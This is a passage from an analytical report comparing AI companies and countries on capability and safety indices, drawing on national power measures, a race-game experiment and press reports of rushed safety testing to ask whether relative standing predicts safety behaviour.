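On a chart of capability against safety, a company above and to the right of another is better on both, and no choice of weights can reverse that order if both components count in a company's favour. The companies that no other company beats on both form a frontier. In the example, A and B are both on it, which makes it clear that choosing between them is a matter of values. Concordia instead draws a danger frontier of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these are reasoning models.

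A chart also has weaknesses. Stretching one axis makes differences along it look more important, which in effect gives that axis a hidden weight. Because the chart gives no total, readers may take a simple average without noticing that they have chosen a weight. The chart can show the safety gap only if its author marks the safe level on it.

For most purposes the chart is still better than a composite, because readers can decide for themselves how to weigh capability against safety. It needs error bars, the date of each score and a second version with another safety measure, because Google and xAI change position so much between the two. A composite is worth the loss of information only when somebody has to make a single choice, and even then it may be unnecessary. A hospital choosing an AI system could set a minimum for each kind of safety it cares about and then buy the most capable system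 that passes, without deciding how many points of capability a point of safety is worth.

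## Measuring the standing of states

Published rankings of AI companies score capability and safety separately, but several indices of countries add the two together. A country's total is harder to interpret than a company's would be, because a country has many developers, may depend on chips and minerals that other countries control, and can reduce risks through laws and public institutes as well as through its companies.

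### From developers to a country

The July 2026 safety scores from the Future of Life Institute cover five American companies, if Google DeepMind counts as American, and three Chinese ones. There are several ways to turn them into a national score:

| National score | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best company | 2.66 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| Average company | 1.78 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Worst company | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

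The United States leads in each comparison, but the gap between the best companies is ten times as large as the gap between the worst. Google DeepMind is hard to place because it is based in London but belongs to an American company. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced, assigns it to the United Kingdom. If Google DeepMind is counted as British, the American average falls to 1.73 and the United Kingdom comes first with 2.01, because Google DeepMind is its only company on the list.

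The score of a country's best company shows what its developers know how to do, while the lowest score shows what its government tolerates. Neither measures the national risk, because every developer adds to it. If five developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the country's chance of having one would be almost 10 percent. A country with a single developer at 5 percent would be safer, although its average developer would be more dangerous.

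Measuring capability raises a similar problem, because a country's chips may be split among several developers. A country with 5 million AI chips spread evenly over five companies can give any one project at most 1 million, unless the companies merge their efforts. A country with only 2 million chips, all in one state project, could run a larger one. A forecast of which country will build a decisive system first therefore needs to account for both how many chips each country has and how concentrated they are.

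### Inputs that a country may not control

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the supply of each AI input is by summing the squares of the suppliers' market shares, in percent. Four equal suppliers score 2,500, and a single supplier scores 10,000. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Part of the supply chain | Concentration |
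|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in electronics | About 9,800 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

The printing machines come from one Dutch company and China produces almost all the gallium, so neither the United States nor China controls everything its developers need. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing an input altogether, since a higher price for it would barely change the cost of the finished product.

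An average can hide a country's serious weakness, because a high score for research would make up for a low one for access to chips. A country without enough chips can't train large models, however strong its research, so the lower score would better reflect its standing. Such a weakness need not be permanent. Akimitsu finds that mineral reserves are less concentrated than refining, so other countries could build refineries. Ideally, an index would show how long it would take a country to replace each input.

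China may have an advantage in electricity. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the capacity of China's data centres equals about 0.72 percent of its generating capacity, a smaller proportion than in the United States, and that its grid has more room for growth.

Military use is harder to measure because governments keep much of it secret. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts whether a country endorsed two international declarations on military AI. The United States endorsed both, and China endorsed only the first, from 2023. These endorsements are evidence about diplomacy but show little about how either country's armed forces use AI.

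### Inside Stanford's index

The best-documented national index is Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which scores the level of AI activity, development and impact in 36 countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes its method. The tool puts each of 42 indicators on a min-max scale from 0 to 100, averages them within eight groups called pillars, and then averages the pillars. Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. Users can change the weights.

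| Pillar | Weight | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 22.9% | Private investment, new companies, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | AI laws, a national strategy, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Papers submitted to six conferences |
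| Education | 5.7% | AI degree courses in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Social media posts and their tone |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers |

The responsible AI pillar counts papers on subjects such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. It excludes spending, tests of AI systems and company behaviour. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that papers do not fully represent responsible AI. They considered the subject relatively important but gave it a low weight of 5.7 percent because the data are limited and may overlap with the research pillar.

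With that weight, the pillar can hardly affect the top of the ranking. In the 2023 data, the United States scored 70.06 and China 40.17. Even if the United States had received 100 for responsible AI and China 0, the pillar would have accounted for only 5.7 of the 29.9 points between them.

Multiplying each indicator's weight by its pillar's weight gives its share of the total, and some of these shares are odd. A country's internet speed makes up 3.7 percent, slightly more than the number of notable AI models it produced. LinkedIn data on hiring, skills and migration make up 7.6 percent, more than the whole responsible AI pillar, even though few people in China use LinkedIn. The policy pillar counts AI laws regardless of what they do, so a law that speeds up data centre construction could count as much as one that requires safety tests.

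*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition of Stanford's tool, which uses data up to 2024 and fewer indicators than before. India Weekly lists seven pillars. The new list adds talent, drops education and diversity, and keeps responsible AI. Republic World (2025) reports scores of 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom. Stanford HAI, the institute that runs the tool, plans another update by the end of 2026.

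Republic World describes India's third place as a rise from seventh a year earlier, but the 2024 edition had ranked India fourth. Stanford may have recalculated the older ranking with the new indicators. If so, the change of method alone moved India from fourth to seventh in that ranking.

### How other indices count safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* covers only safety. It scores 40 countries on their cybersecurity and AI incidents, safety institutes, laws and policies, research, international participation and plans for existential risk. In February 2025 it gave the United States 76.0 out of 100, the United Kingdom 74.6 and China 72.7. Like Stanford's tool, it does not measure spending.

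Some of the index's components are poor evidence of safety. A country scores better for having a national AI safety institution, and the list of institutions includes an Argentine government unit set up to use AI in policing. Argentina took part in none of the ten international activities the index counts, yet it ranks 13th. Denmark, which also took part in none but has no listed institution, ranks 37th. Countries also lose points for reported AI incidents, so heavy use of AI or a freer press could make a country look less safe.

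The index measures research by counting papers and patents. China had 9,521 safety papers and the United States had 9,319, but Singapore had the highest share of safety papers in its AI research, at 9.1 percent. The count shows which countries contribute most to the field, and the share shows how much priority a country gives to safety within its own research, but neither shows whether the research worked.

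The part on existential risk gives 60 percent of its weight to government strategy, but no country had a strategy that qualified. The other 40 percent comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 company grades, the highest of which was a D+. This part therefore separates countries only by the low grades of a few companies, and the results depend on decisions such as assigning Google DeepMind to the United Kingdom.

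Counting institutes also misses changes in what they do. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, notes that the United States and the United Kingdom have renamed their AI safety institutes, and describes a shift from setting limits on AI towards technical standards and the risks of international competition. A better index would include each institute's budget, staff and access to unreleased models.

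Governments also use AI themselves, in areas such as welfare and policing. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI found public services to be the weakest area it covers. Governments often regulate private AI while failing to disclose or monitor their own systems.

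Two other indices do not include safety as a main heading. The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranks 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment, according to Fattorini and colleagues. (A trade association launched a different index with the same name in September 2026, which covers seven pillars of AI capability, according to WITSA (2026).) China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information and Peking University score 46 countries on basic support, resources and environment, research, industry, and international cooperation.

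The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. A government that relaxed its rules and gained more in capability than it lost in responsibility would therefore rise in the ranking.

| Index | Is safety included? | What counts towards it |
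|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | As part of responsible AI, 5.7% in the 2024 edition | Conference papers |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | It is the whole subject | Laws, institutes, papers, patents, incidents, participation, company grades |
| Fudan's Global AI Governance Index | As part of responsibility, 25% | Indicators of responsible governance |
| Tortoise's Global AI Index | Not a main heading | – |
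| China's Global AI Innovation Index | Not a main heading | – |

### Large countries and rich countries

National AI indices have inherited an old problem from measures of national power, which is how to compare a large, poor country with a small, rich one. The Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts between states, publishes the Composite Index of National Capability. It averages a country's share of the world total in six components:

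(population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy use + military spending + military personnel)/6

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, objected in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such totals ignore what a country has to spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. His measure multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per head:

GDP × GDP/population = GDP²/population

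Suppose country L is large and poor, with 400 million people and a GDP per head of $10,000. Country R is small and rich, with 40 million people and a GDP per head of $60,000. L's GDP is $4 trillion and R's is $2.4 trillion.

| Share of the world total | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5% | 0.5% |
| Urban population | 4% | 0.8% |
| Iron and steel production | 6% | 1.5% |
| Energy use | 5% | 1.2% |
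| Military spending | 2% | 3% |
| Military personnel | 8% | 1% |
| **Average** | **5%** | **1.3%** |

On the composite index, L is 3.75 times as powerful as R. On Beckley's measure, L scores 4 trillion × 10,000, or 4 × 10^16, and R scores 2.4 trillion × 60,000, or 1.44 × 10^17, which makes R 3.6 times as powerful as L. If L's population doubled while its GDP stayed the same, its score would rise on the composite index but halve on Beckley's measure.

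The choice of measure can also change the order of real countries. China has been ahead of the United States on the composite index since the 1990s. Beckley's measure puts the United States ahead by about nine to one (1.5² × 4), because American GDP is roughly one and a half times China's at market exchange rates and the United States has about a quarter of China's population. If GDP is adjusted for local prices, China's economy is about a third larger than the American one, and the American lead on Beckley's measure shrinks to a little over two to one.

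The same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose L has 1 million AI chips but needs 700,000 to serve its population, while R has 600,000 and needs 100,000. L has more chips in total, but R has 500,000 left for research and L has only 300,000. A forecast of who will build the next system should use the number left for research, while an estimate of how much AI the whole country can use should start from the total.

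Dividing by population does not solve the problem. On Stanford's per-person ranking for 2023, Luxembourg came first with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Yet Luxembourg is unlikely to win a race to build the most powerful AI, because the computing power needed to train a frontier model does not depend on a country's population. Beckley's measure avoids this mistake by keeping total GDP in the formula.

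### How large is the gap between the United States and China?

The main AI indices all rank the United States first but differ widely on the size of its lead. Because they use different scales, the last column of the table shows where China's score falls between that of the third-ranked country (0 percent) and that of the United States (100 percent).

| Index | United States | China | Gap | China's position |
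|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 data | 70.06 | 40.17 | 29.9 | 30% |
| Stanford, 2024 data | 78.6 | 36.95 | 41.7 | 27% |
| China's Global AI Innovation Index, 2025 data | 78.44 | 60.49 | 18.0 | 53% |
| Fudan, 2026 edition | 77.5 | 71.4 | 6.1 | At least 69% |

China is closer to India than to the United States by Stanford's count, while on the two Chinese indices it is closer to the United States than to the third-ranked country. The comparison is rough because the third-ranked country is not always the same, but the difference is too large for that to explain most of it.

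The indices also show different trends. 刘 reports that the gap on China's innovation index fell from 22.0 points in 2023 to 20.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025. The gap on Stanford's index grew by about 12 points between 2023 and 2024, although part of that increase may come from the index's new list of indicators.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each index counts as investment. Stanford counts private investment, which in 2023 was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, that indicator gave the United States a lead of about 3.2 points. The indicator excludes state money such as China's $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, which India Weekly mentions. The fund is not directly comparable with one year of private investment, but excluding it makes China look weaker. China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United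 States, and the patent indicator offset roughly two points of the US lead from investment.

Fudan's smaller gap partly reflects its choice of categories. China came first for inclusiveness, scoring 75.1 in a category that includes the supply of open models and help with digital infrastructure for poorer countries. Without that category, the gap would grow from 6.1 points to more than 8. Inclusiveness is relevant to judging a country's conduct, but much less relevant to forecasting who will build a decisive system first.

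The producers of these indices have interests too. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) mentions that China's central government and the city of Shanghai support the Fudan centre. That support doesn't make the centre's figures wrong, and Stanford's choices also happen to favour its own country, but readers have good reason to check the indicators before trusting the total score.

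An executive survey can change the ranking even more. VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* (2026) reports that IMD, a Swiss business school, ranked 70 economies on digital technology and AI in November 2026 and put China seventh, behind Singapore and several European countries. Of the ranking's 88 criteria, 37 are based on executives' opinions. China came second for technology and infrastructure, so other factors, such as governance, lowered its overall place. The ranking is more relevant to a company deciding where to invest than to a forecast of the AI race.

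The best American and Chinese models are much closer than the two countries' scores on Stanford's index. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the top American model had 1,503 points in 2026 and the top Chinese one had 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. This is consistent with estimates that Chinese developers are some months behind. Stanford's vibrancy scores mostly reflect the size of a country's AI sector, so a large gap in those scores is compatible with a small gap between the best models.

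The United States still has more computing power than China. 刘 quotes Li Xiuquan, whose centre worked on the Chinese index, as acknowledging that China has less of it and that the gap in AI venture investment has widened. The Chinese institute also reports that China's leading models are 30.4 percent more efficient, measured as a model's intelligence score divided by its training compute. This ratio favours small models. A model that scores 50 with 1 unit of compute has a ratio of 50, while one that scores 60 with 10 units has a ratio of 6 but is more capable. Efficiency helps forecast what China might do with more chips, but it measures something different from capability, so the two cannot be added together.

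Differences between the indices could affect the race if officials rely on them. American officials might read Stanford's index and believe they have a comfortable lead, while Chinese officials read their own and believe they have nearly caught up. In the 2013 race model, a leader that overestimates its lead chooses more safety than its real lead allows, which gives the runner-up a reason to cut safety and overtake. Separate estimates of the lead in models, chips and electricity would make this kind of misunderstanding less likely than a single total would.

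The safety comparison is even less settled. American companies have better grades on average, but the two countries publish almost the same number of safety papers, and their totals on the *Global Index for AI Safety* are only 3.3 points apart. Those totals date from early 2025, so they don't reflect later changes in either country. Yao describes American policy since then as more deregulatory and credits China with an updated safety governance framework, though Yao works at the same state-backed centre in Shanghai and the contrast may be too favourable to China.

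None of the indices in the first table reports public spending on AI safety, which would be a useful addition. Stanford HAI puts American government contracts and grants for AI of all kinds at about $20.4 billion for the twelve years to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. An annual budget of $100 million for a public AI safety institute would equal about 0.03 percent of that private investment. But a small institute with the power to examine models before release might reduce risk more than a large one that can only publish advice, so an index should list each institute's legal powers next to its budget.

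## Does relative standing predict behaviour?

The race models predict that a larger lead lets a developer take more care over safety, that falling behind leads it to cut safety, and that a race is most dangerous when the leaders are nearly equal. The evidence comes from volunteers playing a race game, two centuries of conflict between states, and scattered reports about AI companies.

The predictions differ for developers far behind the leader. If safety declines as a developer falls behind, the one in last place should be the most careless. If near equality is the problem, a developer just behind the leader should be more careless than one far behind, which has little hope of winning even if it takes more risks. Fitting a straight line from last place to first cannot distinguish these two patterns.

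Research on contests gives some support to both patterns. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites studies in which people took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize. But Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero reported in 2012 that professional weightlifters took greater risks when just behind the leaders. A failed lift harms only the athlete, so neither result shows what people do when their risks could also hurt others.

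### A race game with 172 pairs

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published the race experiment in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. The Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI companies, funded part of the work.

In each round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from then on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

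Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Against a safe rival, a safe move earned 1 unit and an unsafe one earned 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, the figures were 0.6 and 2. The drawback was that a winner might lose all its earnings from the race, with probability

maximum risk × unsafe moves/all moves

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows a player's expected earnings from a nine-round race against a rival that always chose the safe move.

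| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize and carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the 90 percent group, that move raised expected earnings by two-thirds. Players therefore had a strong reason to get slightly ahead but much less reason to build a big lead.

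Losers faced no risk, so a player who was sure to lose would always earn more from unsafe moves. Recklessness among players who were far behind could therefore reflect those higher earnings rather than a fear of losing. However, the owners of a real developer in last place may lose a great deal if its system causes harm.

### Neither planned hypothesis held up

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gamble, to predict unsafe choices.

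The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. These rates were almost identical even though a winner with the average share of unsafe moves had a 33 percent chance of losing everything in the 60 percent group and a 51 percent chance in the 90 percent group. Players' choices in the gamble did not predict their choices in the race either.

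The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after noticing that many players started with an unsafe move and then reacted to their rivals. This group chose the unsafe move 64.0 percent of the time. The difference, which one caption in the paper reverses, was barely statistically significant. But 69 percent of the analysed players in this group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference was no longer significant in the analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

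### What the players responded to

The findings about rivals and race position come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next move. When the two were level and the player had just made a safe move, the player's odds of choosing the unsafe move next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe as if it had been safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time.

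This effect was weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by only 1.3, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying between players may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence on position is weaker still. The researchers ran two full versions of their main regression, one of which also included each player's first-round choice. The table shows how the odds of an unsafe move changed with each step a player was ahead.

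| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −21% | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +23% | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +28% | +23% |

Falling behind was associated with more risk-taking only among players whose last move had been safe. After two safe moves, a player with a 50 percent chance of taking the risk when level would have about a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This result was significant in the version that included the first-round choice (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players whose last move had been unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead took more risks. The difference between the two groups was significant in both versions.

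In a simpler analysis that assumed position affected everyone equally, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, but the result was not statistically significant. The claim in the title that falling behind drives unsafe development therefore does not describe the average player in the experiment.

Part of the difficulty is that position in this game is a record of past choices. Every safe move gains 1 step and every unsafe one gains 1.5, so

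lead = 0.5 × (player's unsafe moves − rival's unsafe moves)

Players who like the unsafe move tend to be ahead because they have used it more often. If they keep using it, being ahead will correlate with recklessness even if position has no effect on how anyone plays. A better experiment would give some players a random head start, so that their position did not depend on how they had played.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions do not establish causation. They also built a mathematical model with four strategies, which reproduced the broad differences between the groups. But each strategy either always makes the same move or copies the rival's last one. No strategy depends on who is ahead, so the model's success is not evidence that falling behind affects behaviour.

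The experiment is tentative evidence that people tend to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. A forecast of who will cut safety should therefore consider rivals' recent behaviour as well as relative standing. However, players saw every choice their rival made, whereas a company may not know how thoroughly its rivals test. The regressions also do not include the size of the gap between players, regardless of who was ahead, so they do not test the prediction about near equality.

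### Whether power indices predict who wins

States have a much longer record than AI companies, and scholars of international relations have spent decades testing whether indices of national power predict wars and lesser disputes. Going to war is a very different decision from cutting safety tests, but this research shows how well a measure of relative standing can predict behaviour when researchers have plenty of data.

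The standard measure is the capability ratio, which is one country's score on the Composite Index of National Capability divided by the pair's total. The imaginary countries L and R scored 5 and 1.3 percent, so L's ratio is 5/6.3, or 0.79. If the ratio measures power well, L should usually prevail over R.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the ratio on the outcomes of militarised disputes and found it barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to find how the same underlying data could best predict the outcomes, and the resulting measure was about ten times as good. So the data contained useful information about who would win, but the usual way of combining them lost most of it.

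This is a reason to be cautious about averaging the components of AI capability or safety with equal weights. It also supports Ravallion's suggestion that weights should come from outcomes. But that method needs many past cases, and nobody has a record of hundreds of AI races to estimate the weights from.

The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion about when conflict is most likely. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated a study by Reed and colleagues using their own scores, their result differed from the original. They found that conflict was always most likely when the country that benefited less from the existing arrangement was much stronger than the other. The AI counterpart might be a developer with excellent models but few customers. A capability ranking would not distinguish it from a leading developer that is content with its position.

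Michael Beckley found that GDP multiplied by GDP per head predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over two centuries better than measures of gross resources did. China in the mid-nineteenth century illustrates why. Its economy was larger than Britain's, but most of its output went on feeding a huge population, and it lost both Opium Wars.

Other ways of deducting a population's needs can give a different order. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure called surplus domestic product, which subtracts only the cost of keeping everyone alive. If that costs $1,000 a person, L has $3.6 trillion left and R has $2.36 trillion, so L is ahead, whereas Beckley's measure put R ahead. A researcher who replaces a crude index with a more thoughtful one still has to check it against events.

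If power is a capacity, a capable country may still lose, so a poor forecast doesn't prove that an index measures power badly. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which the United States failed to achieve its goals, though few people would say that it was less powerful than North Vietnam. But someone who wants to predict behaviour still needs an index that predicts it, however well the index measures power.

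Kitchen also warns that these indices can move when countries' actual power hasn't changed. In 2014 Nigeria updated the way it calculated its GDP, and the figure rose by 89 percent overnight. Anyone studying how countries react to changes in power would have to remove such jumps first. Jumps in AI rankings caused by changes to the tests would have to be removed too.

### Whether equal powers fight more

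Theorists have long disagreed about whether equality between states makes war more likely, and two centuries of data have not settled the matter. Power transition theorists expect war when a challenger is catching up with the dominant country, much as the race models predict trouble when two developers are close. Balance-of-power theorists expect equal countries to be more cautious because neither can be sure of winning. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still do not agree on whether equality or a large imbalance is more likely to lead to disputes, and argues that they have generally overlooked how a country's strength declines with distance.

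Equality of strength and conflict are correlated in some data, but Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, attributes this to how states form rather than to equality itself. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up. Neighbours that became independent together have similar strength, and it stays similar because relative power changes slowly. The conditions in which they emerged can also lead them into conflict. When Gibler took those conditions into account, the link between equality and disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between equality and wars at all.

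AI companies could produce the same kind of false pattern. Developers close in capability often sell to the same customers and recruit from the same small group of researchers. If they cut corners, competition for customers and staff might be the cause, and they might do the same even if one of them were six months ahead.

Size can also obscure the effect of relative standing. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre, 2008) finds that unequal pairs of countries appear less prone to conflict, but that the risk rises when one country gains power, because powerful countries have more reasons and more means to fight. For example, if doubling one country's power raised the risk by 50 percent because of its size and lowered it by 20 percent because the pair became less equal, the combined effect would be 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, a 20 percent increase in risk.

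A lead in AI can grow because the follower slows down, which leaves the most capable system no more dangerous than before, or because the leader speeds up, which also widens the safety gap. A study that recorded only the lead would not distinguish these cases, and might conclude that leads do not affect safety when two effects had cancelled out.

The balance between states would also be harder to measure for AI than it was for steel and soldiers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI is difficult to count and that current assessments of it are often inaccurate, so rival governments may disagree about who is ahead. Each might enter a conflict believing it would win. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about past arms races rather than on a test with AI.

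### Reports of rushed testing

The most direct evidence about AI companies comes from people who worked on the tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. All three articles relay the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

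Some of the reduction could be harmless. GPT-4 was a large and unfamiliar advance, and testers of later models could reuse earlier methods and software. But the report's sources also described the tests as less thorough, and one current tester told the newspaper that more powerful models required more caution.

OpenAI's case fits the prediction about near equality better than the one about falling behind, since the company was at or near the front at the time. The report describes general pressure from several rivals, so the case does not show a reaction to any particular event.

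Earlier cases have clearer timing. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressured to fit the main safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The dates suggest that OpenAI timed the announcement with Google in mind, but they don't prove that it would have tested for longer if the conference had been later.

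Google's response to ChatGPT is a better example of a company that had fallen behind. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team, who thought Bard was not ready. Google said she passed the decision to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental release.

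After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman publicly responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI's next release, o3-mini, came out at the end of that month, which was roughly the timing he had given before R1 appeared, so a company's promise to move faster is not enough to show that it sped up.

Anthropic may have used its lead to go slowly when it delayed releasing its Mythos model in 2026, as the theoretical models predict a leader will. But Mythos was also unusually capable and so potentially more dangerous to release, and Anthropic might have waited just as long with a smaller lead.

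These reports probably give a distorted picture of how often companies cut testing. Staff have a reason to contact a journalist when they think a test was too short, but hardly any when it went as planned, while companies that take extra care like to say so themselves. A count of news stories would therefore reflect what people choose to disclose more than how companies respond to rivals.

### How to test for a reaction

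A proper test would need planned release dates from before a rival's announcement, and the number of days and people assigned to safety testing. It would also need a comparison company that the announcement did not threaten. Suppose better software let the comparison company cut its testing from 60 days to 45, while a threatened company with the same improvement cut its testing from 60 days to 20. The software would account for 15 days of the threatened company's cut, and the rival's announcement might account for the other 25.

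Even this would work only if the announcement came as a surprise. Companies often time their releases around one another, as the four launches in eight days in July 2026 suggest. If a company had already shortened its tests because it expected a rival's launch, its testing would not change after the launch, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that it had not reacted.

Most of the necessary records are private. A regulator could collect them without publishing them, and could ask for the original testing schedule as well as the final one. Another option is to run simulations, which Kitchen recommends for studying whether an advantage on paper turns into real influence. People who have run AI companies could play through a race in which the organisers assigned leads at random. Their choices would still be hypothetical, but they would know far more about the pressures than volunteers playing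 for £2.

### Whether capable companies get better grades

If a lead lets a company do more on safety, one might expect the most capable companies to have the best safety scores. The capability ranking of August 12, 2026 is detailed enough to compare most pairs of the six companies that also appear in the Institute's index. The table counts the pairs in which the more capable company also had the higher safety score, and gives the probability of at least that much agreement if capability and safety were unrelated.

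| Safety measure | Companies | Pairs compared | More capable company safer | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's July scores | 6 | 11 | 8 | 22% |
| Same, American companies that answered its survey | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8% |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | 5 | 8 | 8 | 3% |

In the Institute's scores, all three exceptions involve xAI, which was more capable than Google, Meta and Z.ai but had a worse grade. The Risk Index has no exceptions, but it covers older models, and some of its tests may partly measure capability. The 3 percent figure is also weak evidence, because it is the lowest of three results from overlapping groups of companies.

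Overall, more capable companies tend to have better safety scores, but this doesn't show that their lead made them safer. Money could also explain the pattern, because a rich company can buy more chips and hire more safety researchers. Its capability and safety could then both improve even if neither affected the other.

Disclosure also complicates the comparison, because the Institute's scores depend partly on what companies reveal, and the four American companies that answered its survey include the two with the best models. Restricting the comparison to those four removes the difference in survey response but also removes xAI, the main exception. Causation could also run from behaviour to standing, because customers may prefer reliable models and their payments fund the next round of chips.

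Statistical controls can't separate these explanations with so few companies. Estimating the effect of capability while controlling for wealth and survey response requires four numbers, including a baseline. With six companies, that leaves only two independent pieces of information for judging whether the estimates are reliable. Even a simple correlation among all nine companies in the Institute's index would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 29 companies, more than there are at the frontier.

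The comparison is also between different developers, while the models predict that the same developer will become more careful as its lead grows. Anthropic may have better grades than xAI because the two companies have had different priorities since they began. Following each company over time would control for such lasting differences. If xAI's safety practices improved each time it moved ahead of a rival and slipped each time it fell back, that would be much stronger evidence for the models than its position in one month's table.

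### How far each prediction holds

The evidence that a larger lead allows more safety is weak. More capable companies tend to score better on safety, and Anthropic delayed a model while it was ahead, but neither fact shows that the lead was the cause. In the experiment, players who were ahead were more careful only if they had just made a safe move.

There is somewhat better evidence that falling behind leads developers to cut corners. Bard is a plausible real case, and the experiment's results are consistent with this for players whose last move was safe. A forecaster could reasonably treat a developer's loss of its lead as a reason to check its testing more closely, but not as evidence that it has already cut corners.

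The claim that near equality between competitors is most dangerous has the least support, even though it is central to the 2013 model. The race experiment did not test it, and the research on states found that an apparent link between equality and conflict could have other causes. The reports about OpenAI fit the claim, but general commercial pressure would explain them equally well. A narrow lead on a capability ranking is therefore a poor basis by itself for predicting that a developer will cut back on safety.

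## Using relative standing to decide when to slow down

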